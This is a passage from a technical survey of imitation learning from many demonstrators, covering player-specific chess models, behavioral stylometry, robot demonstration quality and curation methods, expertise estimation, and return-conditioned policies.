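They also applied it to Rocket League, a video game in which cars play soccer. They had 100 five-minute games, or about eight hours of play, for each of 2,000 players. A prediction counted as correct only if all eight controls, such as steering, throttle and jump, were right. Style vectors raised accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%. Rocket League is closer to Minecraft than chess is, but the network received the exact positions and speeds of the cars and the ball from replay files, not video. They also learned vectors for 10,177 celebrities in an image generator and used them to produce pictures of particular people with a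 different hair color.

A written name could serve as the identity input instead. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) trained a chess network that takes instructions in ordinary language, and some of its training prompts included usernames or the real names of well-known players. The network correctly predicted 55.9% of moves on a test with varied prompts. But those prompts mixed names with ratings, openings and other details, so the score doesn't show whether the network imitates the player named. It might respond to a famous name only by playing well.

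### Learning a new player from 20 games

Tang and colleagues' system, Maia4All, needs far fewer games from each new person because it first learns from many frequent players, called prototypes. Tang and colleagues chose these players evenly across Maia-2's 11 rating levels and gave the model a separate vector for each. They then trained both the vectors and the rest of the network on the prototypes' games.

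For a new player $u$, training then adjusts only that player's vector $e_u$ and leaves the network unchanged:

$$\min_{e_u}\;-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i,e_u)$$

Training only a single vector leaves little room for memorization. The vector also starts from a good guess. A second network estimates which prototypes the new player's games resemble, and the vector starts as a weighted average of those prototypes' vectors.

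Tang and colleagues tested this on 110 players the network had not seen. With about 20 games from each player, accuracy was 53.2%, compared with 51.4% for Maia-2. Fitting a vector without the prototype stage gave only 51.9%. Using 500 games instead of 20 added less than half a percentage point.

The gain from 20 games is about as large as the gain from fine-tuning on 5,000, but much smaller than the gain from fine-tuning for the most active players. Some of it may also be unrelated to the individual, because Maia-2 did not receive the extra training on the prototypes' games, which could have improved its predictions for everyone.

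*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) isolates the effect of identity more cleanly. The model adjusts the predictions of Maia-3, which already takes the player's rating into account, using a vector of 32 numbers learned for each player. It also learns a generic vector for unknown players, so Carlson could compare the two on the same decisions. For players rated above 2500, the personal vector lowered the behavior-cloning loss by 0.41% and hardly changed which move the model ranked first. It improved predictions for only 61.5% of the players. Matilda had at most 1,500 decisions, or roughly 40 games, from most of them, so more data might have helped.

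Personal vectors improved predictions more for weaker players. The gain was 0.28% at ratings from 2250 to 2500 and 1.39% at ratings from 1000 to 1250, where players choose from a wider range of moves. The gain was also concentrated in the opening. With less than ten seconds on the clock, the personal vector made predictions slightly worse, so a player's habits may matter less when the player is rushed.

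On players held out of training, a vector fitted to ten decisions made the model worse. It broke even after about 60 decisions, or two games, and reached a gain of 0.94% after 500. Starting from the average vector of players with similar ratings gave a gain of 0.81% before any fitting. However, the resulting vectors contained much more information about strength, and a simple linear model explained 48% of the variation in players' ratings from them, compared with 12% when the vectors started from zero. Carlson's result suggests that part of what a model learns quickly about a new person is how good they are.

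### Recognizing a player is easier than playing like one

Behavioral stylometry means identifying people from their decisions alone. One method runs every player's fine-tuned network on a set of anonymous games and picks the network that predicts the most moves, but this is slow with thousands of candidates. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a network that turns each game into a vector of 512 numbers. Averaging the vectors of a player's games gives a vector for the player. To identify who played a set of anonymous games, the method averages the vectors of those games and finds the known player whose vector points in the most similar direction.

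Training pulls a game's vector toward its own player's average and pushes it away from everyone else's. If $S_j$ is the scaled similarity between the game's vector and the average for player $j$, and $k$ is the true player, the loss is

$$L=-S_k+\log\sum_j e^{S_j}$$

The true player's average leaves out the game being compared, which would otherwise partly match itself. Given 100 of a player's games, the network picked out that player from thousands of candidates with 98% accuracy, but it can't play chess.

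Networks that play can also identify people. The style-vector method fits a new vector to the anonymous games and looks for the closest match among the vectors of known players.

| Method | Candidates | Anonymous games | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuned network per player | 400 | 100 | 98% |
| Style vectors, chess | 47,864 | 100 | 94.4% |
| Style vectors, Rocket League | 2,000 | 100 | 86.7% |
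| Maia4All's matching network | 1,100 | about 20 | 89% |

These figures are much higher than the same systems' accuracy at predicting moves, because small advantages add up. Suppose a player's own network predicts 55% of that player's moves and every other network predicts 50%. Over 4,000 moves, or about 100 games, the right network gets about 2,200 correct and each wrong one about 2,000. A gap that large rarely disappears by chance, even with 399 wrong networks, so the right network can usually be identified even though it fails to predict 45% of the moves.

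McIlroy-Young and colleagues' paper on the fine-tuned networks gives a general bound. If the right network's accuracy is higher than the others' by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, the wrong accuracy is at least one half, and there are $n$ candidates, then identification succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ given

$$m>\frac{24}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln n+\ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

moves. For 400 candidates and a 90% chance of success, the example above needs at most about 19,900 moves by this formula, which is cautious. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 1,700, so recognition can work among tens of thousands of people.

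A recognizer can also rely on one distinctive habit, such as a favorite opening, and ignore everything else. Given ten games, the fine-tuned networks identified the right player 86% of the time. This fell to 47% without the first ten plies and to 11% without the first 30. Part of the drop comes from having fewer moves to judge, and with 100 games the three figures were 98%, 95% and 55%. People's mistakes are distinctive too. Using only blunders from 100 games, McIlroy-Young and colleagues identified players 98.9% of the time.

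### What move accuracy misses

Move accuracy gives a model no credit for reproducing the variety in a person's choices. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, therefore propose comparing the overall pattern of a model's moves with the player's. They represent each move by the board before and after it and compress this into a point on a two-dimensional map. After dividing the map into a 15 by 15 grid, they count how often the player's moves and the model's moves fall in each cell. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares, $P$ and $Q$:

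$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12D(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and, with logarithms to base 2, at most 1.

They tested the measure on 16 leading players of the 20th century, including Fischer and Kasparov. The divergence between two sets of games was at most 0.069 when the same player had played both and at least 0.101 when the players were different, so the measure can distinguish the players. They then gave Maia-2 a new vector for each player, keeping the rest of the network frozen, and tried it with and without a limited search through future moves.

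| Model | Move accuracy | Divergence from the player |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| With a vector for the player | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| With the vector and search | 26.3% | 0.101 |

The two measures give sharply different results for search. Sogliuzzo and colleagues suggest that search may produce moves typical of the player even when they differ from the move the player made. They also warn that search and the compression may simply smooth the distributions and make them look alike.

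The second possibility is serious because a grid of 225 cells can't distinguish most chess moves. A model could have the right share of moves in every cell while often choosing the wrong move for the position. Without search, the models always played their most probable move, which removes variety, so sampling from the same models might lower the divergence without adding search. The best imitation has an average divergence of 0.101 from the player it imitates, the same as the divergence between the two most similar grandmasters in the study.

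The behavior-cloning loss on new games is a simpler alternative, since it rewards variety while still accounting for the position each move belongs in. Maia4All and Matilda both improve this loss. But it only scores moves in games the person played, so a model can do well on it and still play very differently from the person once it has to continue from its own moves.

### Blending two players

Averaging style vectors produces a working policy that doesn't imitate any one person. When Omi and colleagues trained a new vector on the combined games of two players, it was close to the average of the two players' separate vectors. In one example, the averaged player's emphasis on things like king safety also fell between that of the original players.

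To blend skill, they moved gradually from a weak player's vector $u_w$ to a strong player's $u_s$:

$$u=(1-\lambda)u_w+\lambda u_s,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1$$

They did this for 100 pairs and had each blend play 1,000 games against the strong player's model. The blend's win rate rose roughly linearly with λ. They could also change one trait at a time. For example, they took the average vector of players who made unusually good use of their two bishops and subtracted the whole population's average vector. Adding the difference to 2,000 other players' vectors increased that trait and had modest effects on other traits.

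None of this shows that a blend plays coherently. Training on two people's combined games mixes their choices in each situation, so the blend may make some moves like one person and some like the other. Suppose one player trades queens early to reach a quiet endgame, while the other keeps the queens on and attacks. A blend might keep the queens on like the second player and then play passively like the first. Averaged over thousands of games, its habits would still look halfway between theirs. The win rates make it unlikely that blending badly damages play, but a policy can win a normal share of its games in a style no person would have.

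Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, combine individuals differently. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Karvonen's chess network for each of ten grandmasters. On average, a grandmaster's own copy predicted 48.3% of that grandmaster's moves, compared with 46.6% for the other nine copies and 46.3% for the original network, so most of the gain over the original was specific to the person.

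Chess models trained to predict a grandmaster's moves did not play as well as grandmasters. The model trained on Magnus Carlsen's games matched 49% of his moves but scored only 63% against the weakest setting of Stockfish. The models also lost some games by making illegal moves.

Frisoni and colleagues then combined the five strongest copies into one network. At each layer, a small learned component called a router picks two of the five for the current position. The combined network scored about 69% against the weakest Stockfish, compared with 66% for the best single copy. It also beat three control networks whose copies had learned from random portions of the same games, so dividing the data by person helped.

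The router gave the two chosen copies at least 60% of its total weight in 84% of cases, compared with less than 1% in the controls. But the chosen copies can change from one position to the next, and even between layers while the network computes a single move. The combined network plays better than any of the individual models, but it doesn't imitate one grandmaster throughout a game.

### What web video lacks

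Recognizing or imitating a person requires knowing which recordings are theirs. Lichess encourages people to keep one account, but an account can still be an unreliable label for a person. In the raw data for accounts rated above 3000, Carlson found that between 76% and 98% of the decisions came from chess programs or accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. A video channel is an even less reliable label, because several people may appear on it and one person may appear on several channels.

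The amount of video per person is less of an obstacle for prolific creators. NitroGen's raw collection averages about 87 hours per creator, far more than the eight hours per player in the Rocket League study. However, the Rocket League data included exact actions, while a video dataset often has only inferred ones. If the contractors' habits influence the inferred labels, the labels could lose the small differences that distinguish one player from another. Occasional uploaders offer much less material. Maia4All can adapt to a new player with about four hours of chess, but only after training on prototype players with long histories.

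Imitating a particular person also raises the question of consent. McIlroy-Young and colleagues used public games and anonymized the players they modeled, but they warn that stylometry can expose people who want to stay anonymous. They also worry that others could use a model of a specific person to rehearse an encounter with that person or to replace their work. Someone who publishes a game or video has not necessarily agreed to either use.

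## Choosing whose demonstrations to keep

Imitating one person requires enough recordings that are known to be theirs. A designer who lacks these may still know whom the policy should not imitate, such as beginners or careless robot operators, and can take their recordings out before training. Researchers call this filtering or curation. It changes the weights of the mixture. If the designer gives demonstrator $k$'s frames a weight $c_k$, the ideal memoryless policy becomes

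$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_k c_k\,n_k(s)\,\pi_k(a\mid s)}{\sum_j c_j\,n_j(s)}$$

where $n_k(s)$ is again the number of frames in which demonstrator $k$ was in situation $s$.

Removing a person means setting $c_k$ to zero. Everyone else's share then grows, but only in situations where the removed person appeared. Suppose a novice supplies 10% of the frames in forests and 90% of those in lava caves, because experts rarely fall into the caves. Without the novice, the policy acts almost as before in forests, but in lava caves it has only a tenth as much data to learn from.

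Removing episodes changes the policies $\pi_k$ as well as their weights, because the remaining episodes are not a representative sample of what each person does. Suppose a novice robot operator grasps an object well 40% of the time, and that a good grasp leads to success 90% of the time and a bad one 30%. Out of 100 episodes, 36 succeed after a good grasp and 18 after a bad one. Keeping only the successes raises the share of good grasps from 40% to 67%, but a third of the remaining grasps are bad.

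Expertise weighting keeps everyone's recordings but gives some of them less influence. The weights can depend on the situation, so the same person's recordings may get a high weight for building and a low one for fighting. Someone first has to estimate each person's expertise, since the recordings aren't labeled with it.

Each of these measures gives up some data, so it helps only if including less skilled people's recordings makes the policy worse than leaving them out. Robot experiments can test this well because the researchers know who operated the robot and what the task was.

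### Six operators of known experience

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced robomimic, the benchmark that most of this research uses. Six people remotely controlled a simulated robot arm, and each recorded 50 successful demonstrations of every task. The researchers labeled two operators "better" (experienced), two "okay" (adequate) and two "worse" (inexperienced). In the Can task, the arm moves a drink can into a bin. In the Square task, it fits a square nut over a rod, which takes more precision. The operators all had the same goal, so they differed only in skill and style.

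The 2021 results for Square compared a memoryless policy with a recurrent one, a network that carries information forward from earlier steps.

| Operators in the training data | Demonstrations | Memoryless policy | Recurrent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Okay | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Better | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Worse and Better | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Okay and Better | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
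| All six | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |

Adding the Worse operators' recordings to the Better operators' lowered the memoryless policy's success rate by 12 percentage points and made most of the other algorithms in the study worse, but it raised the recurrent policy's success rate by seven points. The recurrent policy possibly improved because a policy with memory can distinguish a slow, hesitant operator from a quick one and avoid mixing their habits. Its memory covers only ten steps, or half a second, but that may be enough to detect how fast the arm is moving. Demonstration quality still affected the recurrent policy, which reached 84.0% success when it learned from 200 demonstrations by a single experienced operator.

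### What a weaker operator's demonstration is worth

These success rates don't show how many Worse demonstrations it takes to replace a Better one. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, measured this exchange rate on the same recordings. They trained recurrent policies on sets of 10 to 100 demonstrations, varying the share $p$ that came from the Worse operators, and fitted the success rate $S$ to the number of demonstrations $N$:

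$$\log\frac{S}{1-S}=c_p+\beta\log N,\qquad k(p)=\exp\!\left(\frac{c_0-c_p}{\beta}\right)$$

The data multiple $k(p)$ is how many times as large as an all-Better set a set with Worse share $p$ must be to reach the same success rate. The team recorded when each test episode first succeeded, so it could score the same policies under different time limits.

| Task | Multiple for all-Worse data, 25-second limit | 100-second limit |
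|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.55 | 1.11 |
| Can | 1.88 | 1.61 |

On Square, 62 Worse demonstrations are therefore as useful for training as 40 Better ones under robomimic's usual limit of 25 seconds. With more time, most of the difference disappears. Policies trained on 100 Worse demonstrations succeeded in 35% of episodes within 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds, while those trained on 100 Better ones rose only from 55% to 57%. The policies had copied their operators' pace. The Worse operators took 1.74 times as long as the Better ones to get from grasping the nut to placing it, and the policies trained on them took 1.95 times as long. On Can, most of the difference remained with the longer limit.

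Mixing the groups cost more than their separate values predict. If mixing left the worth of each group's demonstrations unchanged, the multiple would satisfy

$$\frac{1}{k_{\text{add}}(p)}=(1-p)+\frac{p}{k(1)}$$

For a half-and-half set on Square, this gives 1.22. The real sets needed 13% more demonstrations than that, and the excess hardly changed with the time limit. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, policies trained on half-and-half sets succeeded 47% of the time, less often than policies trained only on the Worse operators. A policy that imitated one operator per episode should have had a success rate between those of the two groups. The mixed sets held only 50 demonstrations from each group, but under the additive prediction they should still have done at least as well as all-Worse sets of the same size.

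Worse demonstrations are longer, so they supplied 66% of the training sequences in the half-and-half sets, but this imbalance doesn't explain the excess. When Guo and colleagues gave every demonstration equal weight, the excess was still 14%. They think differences in speed may be responsible, because a quick and a slow operator take different actions in the same position. Pooling can lower success even when the operators are all skilled. With 40 demonstrations each, policies trained on one of the two Better operators had odds of success about 1.8 times as high as a policy trained on both.

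The Worse demonstrations were still worth keeping, because doubling an all-Better set by adding them raised success at all four sizes tested. Adding 40 Worse demonstrations to 40 Better ones helped as much as adding 18 Better ones. But new Worse demonstrations take about twice as long to record as Better ones. With the 25-second limit, adding them to an existing Better set is cheaper than adding Better ones for the same improvement only if the Worse operators earn less than about a quarter of the Better operators' hourly pay.

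The three skill labels are also crude. When operators were judged individually, one Worse operator's demonstrations were more useful than one Okay operator's, though this comparison rests on three training runs per person. The main results cover only four operators and two simulated tasks, in which the policy received the exact positions of the objects.

### Detours carry over to the policy

Besides working slowly, operators pause and take detours even in successful demonstrations, often because the video feed lags or the controls are awkward. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, tested how much of this a policy copies. The team fine-tuned four copies of π0.5, a general robot policy, to move blocks with two arms. Each copy learned from 100 demonstrations, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained pauses and detours.

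The average path of the demonstrators' wrists was 0.215 meters longer in the most contaminated set than in the cleanest. The policy's path grew by 0.194 meters, about 90% as much, but it copied only about 45% of the increase in jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes. The policy therefore smoothed the motion but still followed the longer route, and it took 32.6 seconds to finish instead of 25.3.

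A policy that imitated clean demonstrations in some episodes and contaminated ones in others would also have a longer average path. Other measurements suggest that consecutive plans also conflicted within episodes. The policy plans its movements in chunks, and with only 20% contaminated data, the jump in velocity from one chunk to the next rose from 36% to 58%, although the average jerk barely changed. The experiment used one task, and at least some results come from a single training run, so the 90% figure may not hold elsewhere. But the experiment shows why a filter that keeps every successful demonstration can miss bad habits.

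### Good-looking demonstrations and useful ones

The obvious response is to remove slow or clumsy demonstrations. Whether this helps depends on what the policy needs to learn from them. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, rank demonstrations by their effect on the policy's success instead of by how they look. Let $J$ be the policy's expected return, with +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The influence of a demonstration ξ is the change in $J$ per unit of extra weight ε on that demonstration during training:

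$$\Psi(\xi)=\frac{dJ}{d\varepsilon}=-\nabla J^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\xi)$$

Here $\ell(\xi)$ is the behavior-cloning loss on the demonstration, the gradients ∇ are with respect to the network's weights, and $H$ describes the curvature of the total training loss. The formula estimates the effect without retraining the policy for each demonstration. CUPID runs the trained policy 100 times in simulation or 25 times on a real robot, then estimates how much each demonstration raised the probability of the actions the policy took. This counts in the demonstration's favor when the run succeeded and against it when the run failed.

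On three robomimic tasks, a rival method called DemInf kept the demonstrations that ranked highest by the skill labels, but policies trained on the demonstrations CUPID selected did as well or better. A version of CUPID that also penalized erratic demonstrations beat selection by the labels in three of five comparisons. Agia and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations people judge to be best are not necessarily the most useful data. The labels grade operators rather than single recordings, so the result may partly mean that inexperienced operators sometimes record useful demonstrations.

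A test on a real robot shows the difference between quality and usefulness more clearly. The robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up and moved it first. The team then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy slid the bin every time and always failed, while policies trained on CUPID's selections succeeded 84 to 88% of the time. Methods that favored consistent movement rated the more varied pick-and-place demonstrations as poor, so policies trained on their selections kept sliding the bin. Favoring consistent movement did help in a knot-tying task.

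CUPID needs a task with a measurable result, which web video of people doing different things lacks. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, let the designer supply a few examples of desired behavior instead. Their method, QoQ, gives a recorded action $a$ in situation $s$ the score

$$\max_{(s',a')\in D_{\text{val}}} g(s',a')^{\top}g(s,a)$$

where $D_{\text{val}}$ contains the examples and $g$ is the direction in which training on an action would move the network's weights. An action scores highly if learning it would also help the network predict one of the examples. QoQ averages the scores over each episode and keeps the best episodes, because choosing single actions tended to select many near-identical moments.

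One of their tests used a robomimic dataset in which a single operator recorded 100 episodes of putting a can in the correct bin and 100 of tossing it outside. Robomimic calls the tosses failures, but the operator made them on purpose. Because the same person recorded both kinds of episode, neither removing that person's data nor rating their skill would have separated the two. The researchers instead gave QoQ ten successful episodes as examples. If those examples had shown tosses, QoQ would have selected for tosses. Across their simulated experiments, policies trained on QoQ's selection outperformed those from earlier similarity-based methods by up to 23.2%.

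### Selection against random subsets

A selection method can look effective only because the dataset contains more recordings than the policy needs. In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore compared each method with random subsets of the same size and with the full data. They kept 25%, 50% or 75% of robomimic's 300 demonstrations and trained mainly diffusion policies, using the same number of training steps for every subset of a task's demonstrations.

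Their analysis also shows that a quality score can measure something much simpler than intended. One published score adds up the power of the hand's movement at every frequency, so that smooth demonstrations should score low. A standard identity, Parseval's theorem, turns this sum into

$$W=T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x(t)\rVert^2$$

where $x(t)$ is the position of the hand and $T$ is the number of time steps. Putting the same positions in a jerky order leaves the score unchanged. Since the average squared position varies little within a task, $W$ is close to a constant times $T^2$, and ranking by it amounts to ranking by length. On Square, the score and the length of the recording selected exactly the same 150 demonstrations.

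The table shows success rates on Square, where a policy trained on all 300 demonstrations succeeded 79.7% of the time. The diversity column gives results for a simplified version of a method that favors demonstrations with unusual paths.

| Share kept | Random | Shortest | Least jerk | CUPID | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.5% | 63.0% | not tested | 62.8% | 41.7% |
| 50% | 70.7% | 76.5% | 77.6% | 77.2% | 68.5% |
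| 75% | 76.3% | 80.4% | 79.0% | 82.0% | 77.0% |

At 50%, choosing the shortest or the least jerky demonstrations was statistically significantly better than random choice, after correcting for the number of comparisons. No selection significantly beat the full data on any task, but the experiments were too small to rule out a useful gain. The uncertainty range for CUPID at 75% runs from about one point worse than the full data to six points better.

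Selecting the 75 shortest demonstrations kept 60 from the most skilled group and three from the least skilled, whereas a random choice would average 25 from each. Yet success was only half a point higher than with the random subset. This is surprising because a Better demonstration was worth much more in the experiments on data multiples. The shortest recordings may come mostly from easy starting positions and leave the policy unprepared for harder ones, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

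The diversity method did the reverse, keeping 51 demonstrations from the least skilled group and only two from the most skilled, and success fell by 21 points. The skill mix cannot be the whole explanation, because two versions of another diversity method matched each other in how many demonstrations they kept from each skill group, yet their policies succeeded 47% and 58% of the time.

The way researchers test policies can make selecting demonstrations appear to help. Xu and colleagues first tested each policy at several points in training, with 50 episodes each time, and reported the best result. By this measure, keeping the shortest 75% of demonstrations raised success on Square from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested only the finished policies, with 200 episodes each, the same selection lowered success slightly, from 80.5% to 79.5%. With 50 episodes and a true success rate of 80%, chance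 alone typically moves a result by almost six points, and taking the best of many results adds to the error. The 2021 robomimic figures also report the best of repeated tests, so small differences among them are weak evidence.

CUPID's rankings were also unstable. Xu and colleagues computed them with three separately trained policies, and the correlations between the rankings were only 0.16 to 0.31. Averaging the three rankings took 36 hours on a graphics processor for one small dataset, before any training on the selected data.

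### Estimating who is skilled

Instead of deleting recordings, a learner can estimate each person's skill while it learns the policy. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced a method for this called ILEED. It needs to know who made each recording but not how good anyone is. The method assumes that there is one optimal policy $\pi^*$ and that person $i$ follows it imperfectly. With $|A|$ possible actions, the model is

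$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

The expertise $\rho_i(s)$ ranges from 0 for a person who acts at random to 1 for one who acts optimally. For continuous actions such as arm movements, lower expertise means a wider spread around the optimal actions. Training adjusts the shared policy and everyone's expertise together until they best predict the recordings. Someone whose actions agree with the others' in similar situations gets a high estimated expertise, and the policy learns more from that person.

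Differentiating the loss shows how strongly a recorded action affects the shared policy π compared with its effect in ordinary behavior cloning:

$$\frac{\rho_i\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\rho_i\,\pi(a\mid s)+(1-\rho_i)/|A|}$$

Each action is weighted by the probability, under the model, that the person was following the optimal policy rather than acting at random. Suppose there are ten actions and the shared policy gives one of them a probability of 2%. That action gets a weight of 64% if a person rated 0.9 takes it, and 8% if a person rated 0.3 does.

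ILEED's expertise estimates can be sensible. On chess endgames with only kings and pawns, Beliaev and colleagues divided Lichess players into five groups by rating and hid the ratings from the model. Its estimates, which ranged from 0.921 to 0.933, put the groups in the correct order. On Square, ILEED averaged 66.4% success over seven combinations of robomimic's operators, compared with 61.6% for the recurrent policy from 2021. But when the data came from all six operators, the widest range of skill, both scored 78.0%. The gains appeared in narrower groups, including the two Better operators alone (72.7% against 66.0%), so it isn't clear that they came from discounting weak operators.

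ILEED can also combine the skills of specialists. In a simulated game with three tasks, each of three artificial demonstrators had mastered one task and acted almost at random in the other two. The best demonstrator averaged a reward of 0.44, and ILEED's policy averaged 0.70. This was the only main experiment in which ILEED let a demonstrator's expertise vary with the situation, because doing so had not helped in the others.

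The assumption of a single optimal policy fails when people want different things. Return to the drivers who pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and let a share $w$ of them always go right while the rest always go left. Everyone drives perfectly. ILEED can rate everybody as an expert and learn a policy that goes right with probability $w$, at an average loss of

$$H(w)=-w\log w-(1-w)\log(1-w)$$

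Or it can learn to go left always and rate everyone who goes right as acting at random, which costs $w\log|A|$. It prefers to treat the minority as incompetent whenever

$$|A|<e^{H(w)/w}$$

If 10% of the drivers go right, ILEED rates them as less skilled when there are up to 25 possible actions. If 1% go right, it does so with up to 270, so a rarer goal is easier to mistake for a lack of skill. Above these limits, ILEED rates everyone as competent and gives the same mixture as behavior cloning. It never represents two groups of experts with different aims.

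*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random actions with a second policy. Its method, LEOS-IL, assumes that all demonstrators share one optimal and one suboptimal policy and differ only in how much of their data comes from each. This allows for consistent bad habits, which ILEED cannot represent. LEOS-IL trains a network to predict which demonstrator an action came from and uses the predictions to score how likely the action is to be optimal. The learner then trains in a simulator with this score as its reward.

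The recordings cannot show which of the two policies is the good one, because swapping them and replacing every expertise α with 1 − α fits the data equally well. LEOS-IL therefore needs an expert to check a few actions. The main experiments used five checked actions, and one worked about as well. With simulated demonstrators who acted optimally 10 to 90% of the time, LEOS-IL earned a reward of 3,959 on a walking task. ILEED and behavior cloning, which learned from recordings alone, earned 440 and 308, and GAIL, which also practices in the simulator, earned 948. The simulated data came from exactly two policies, as LEOS-IL assumes, so the results don't show how well it would work on recordings of real people.

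One optimal and one suboptimal policy are still too few to describe players in a Minecraft forest, where some chop wood, some hunt and some explore. If the data contained only two goals, LEOS-IL could separate them, and its measure of expertise would be the share of a person's actions that served the goal the expert preferred.

### Narrower data in games

Developers of game-playing agents have usually filtered demonstrations by player rating or by topic. DeepMind used rating for AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program it published in 2019. It first trained a network on 971,000 games by the top 22% of players, then continued training on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, which selected both people and episodes. This second round raised the network's win rate against the game's strongest standard built-in opponent from 87% to 96% in one type of match. Before any reinforcement learning,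 the resulting agent played better than 84% of human players. Its average rating was about 3,700, far below the ratings of the players whose games were used in the second round.

In one experiment, Baker and colleagues fine-tuned VPT on web videos whose descriptions contained phrases such as "new world" or "let's play episode 1". These videos usually show the start of a game. The policy then made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many wooden planks, but it showed no new skills. The filter selected for a stage of the game when most players want a crafting table, not for better players.

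In another experiment, they tuned the policy on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house. The policy then made 213 times as many crafting tables and 59 times as many planks, and it began to make wooden and stone tools. These recordings changed the people, the goal and the time pressure, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstrators' skill. The original rate was 0.19 tables an hour, so a 213-fold increase would be about 40 an hour. That is several times the contractors' rate in ordinary play, so the tuned policy may have learned to make tables without learning when to stop.

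Tuning in this way differs from deleting the rest of the data because the policy has already learned from all of it. Baker and colleagues took versions of VPT from different points in its original training and tuned each one on the same house-building recordings. The later versions generally crafted more, which suggests that the broad training still mattered.

### The skilled vandal

A filter that removes unskilled Minecraft players will keep a fast, precise player who spends the game destroying other people's houses, and will give that player more influence over the policy. If such players supply 2% of the frames and the filter keeps the most skilled 20% of the data, their share rises to as much as 10%. Their share could be much higher in frames recorded next to somebody else's house, where this behavior matters, because few other players do anything there.

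The vandal's recordings are short and smooth, so filters based on how the movement looks have no basis for rejecting them. A filter for success has no basis either, if success means achieving what the player set out to do. Whether CUPID keeps the recordings would depend on how the return is defined. If the return counts wood and tools, the vandal's efficient digging could raise it, and the recordings would stay. Subtracting points for demolished houses would help only if the policy demolished some during its test runs. QoQ might also keep the recordings, because most of an episode could be ordinary digging and walking that resembles the designer's examples.

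ILEED might reject the vandal for the wrong reason, rating the player as incompetent because the others act differently. Because each person gets a single rating, ILEED would then discount the vandal's excellent digging too. If most of the players in the data were vandals, the same method would discount the builders. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that no rating based on behavior alone can determine which group is pursuing the right goal.

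A designer could instead remove the episodes that show vandalism, but they may be hard to recognize. A player who tears down their own shed to build a better one may produce much the same frames as a vandal, because the video doesn't show who owns the building. VPT's data probably contained little vandalism between players, since the team had dropped videos that mentioned multiplayer games. Even so, the policy learned to raid chests in villages, which belong to computer-controlled characters, and it did so more often after being tuned on house building. Keeping the vandal's recordings under a label would preserve the digging skill, but someone would still have to decide which episodes to label.

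## Asking for a good result: returns and quality labels

Quality labels let a designer keep weak recordings in the training data while the policy imitates them less often than strong ones. During training, the network receives each situation with a label for how well the episode went. At run time, the user gives it a label for a good result. A chess rating works similarly, but it describes a person over many games rather than one episode or a few seconds of it.

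The oldest version is return conditioning, which is behavior cloning with the return $g$, the total score of an episode, as an extra input.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to write the ideal solution as

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the policy that plain behavior cloning would learn. An action becomes more probable if it led to the requested return more often than the other actions people took in that situation.

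With several demonstrators, the same rule reweights people as well as actions. Let $w_k(s)$ be demonstrator $k$'s share of the frames in situation $s$, and let $P_k$ be the probabilities for episodes by that demonstrator. Then

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\sum_k\underbrace{\frac{w_k(s)\,P_k(g\mid s)}{\sum_j w_j(s)\,P_j(g\mid s)}}_{\text{weight of the person}}\;\underbrace{\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_k(g\mid s,a)}{P_k(g\mid s)}}_{\text{that person's reweighted actions}}$$

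Suppose an expert supplies 5% of the frames in some situation and then reaches the top score 60% of the time, while everyone else reaches it 10% of the time. Asking for the top score raises the expert's weight from 5% to 24%. The other 76% still comes from ordinary players, in episodes that went well.

### Decision Transformer and its multi-game version

Researchers proposed return conditioning in 2019 for agents that learn by practice. Decision Transformer (2021) made the method popular for learning from recordings. The model is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and it takes the earlier observations, actions and rewards of an episode as input. The user sets a target return at the start, and the system subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the user asks for 100 points and the agent has earned 30, the network's next target is 70.

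The user has to know what return to ask for. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried targets of 6,000, 9,000 and 12,000 for a simulated running robot, and between 0.5 and 1 for a maze. One network that plays many games would need a separate target for each game.

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) replaced the fixed target with a calculation at every step. The network predicts which returns are likely from the present point. The method then shifts these predictions toward higher returns:

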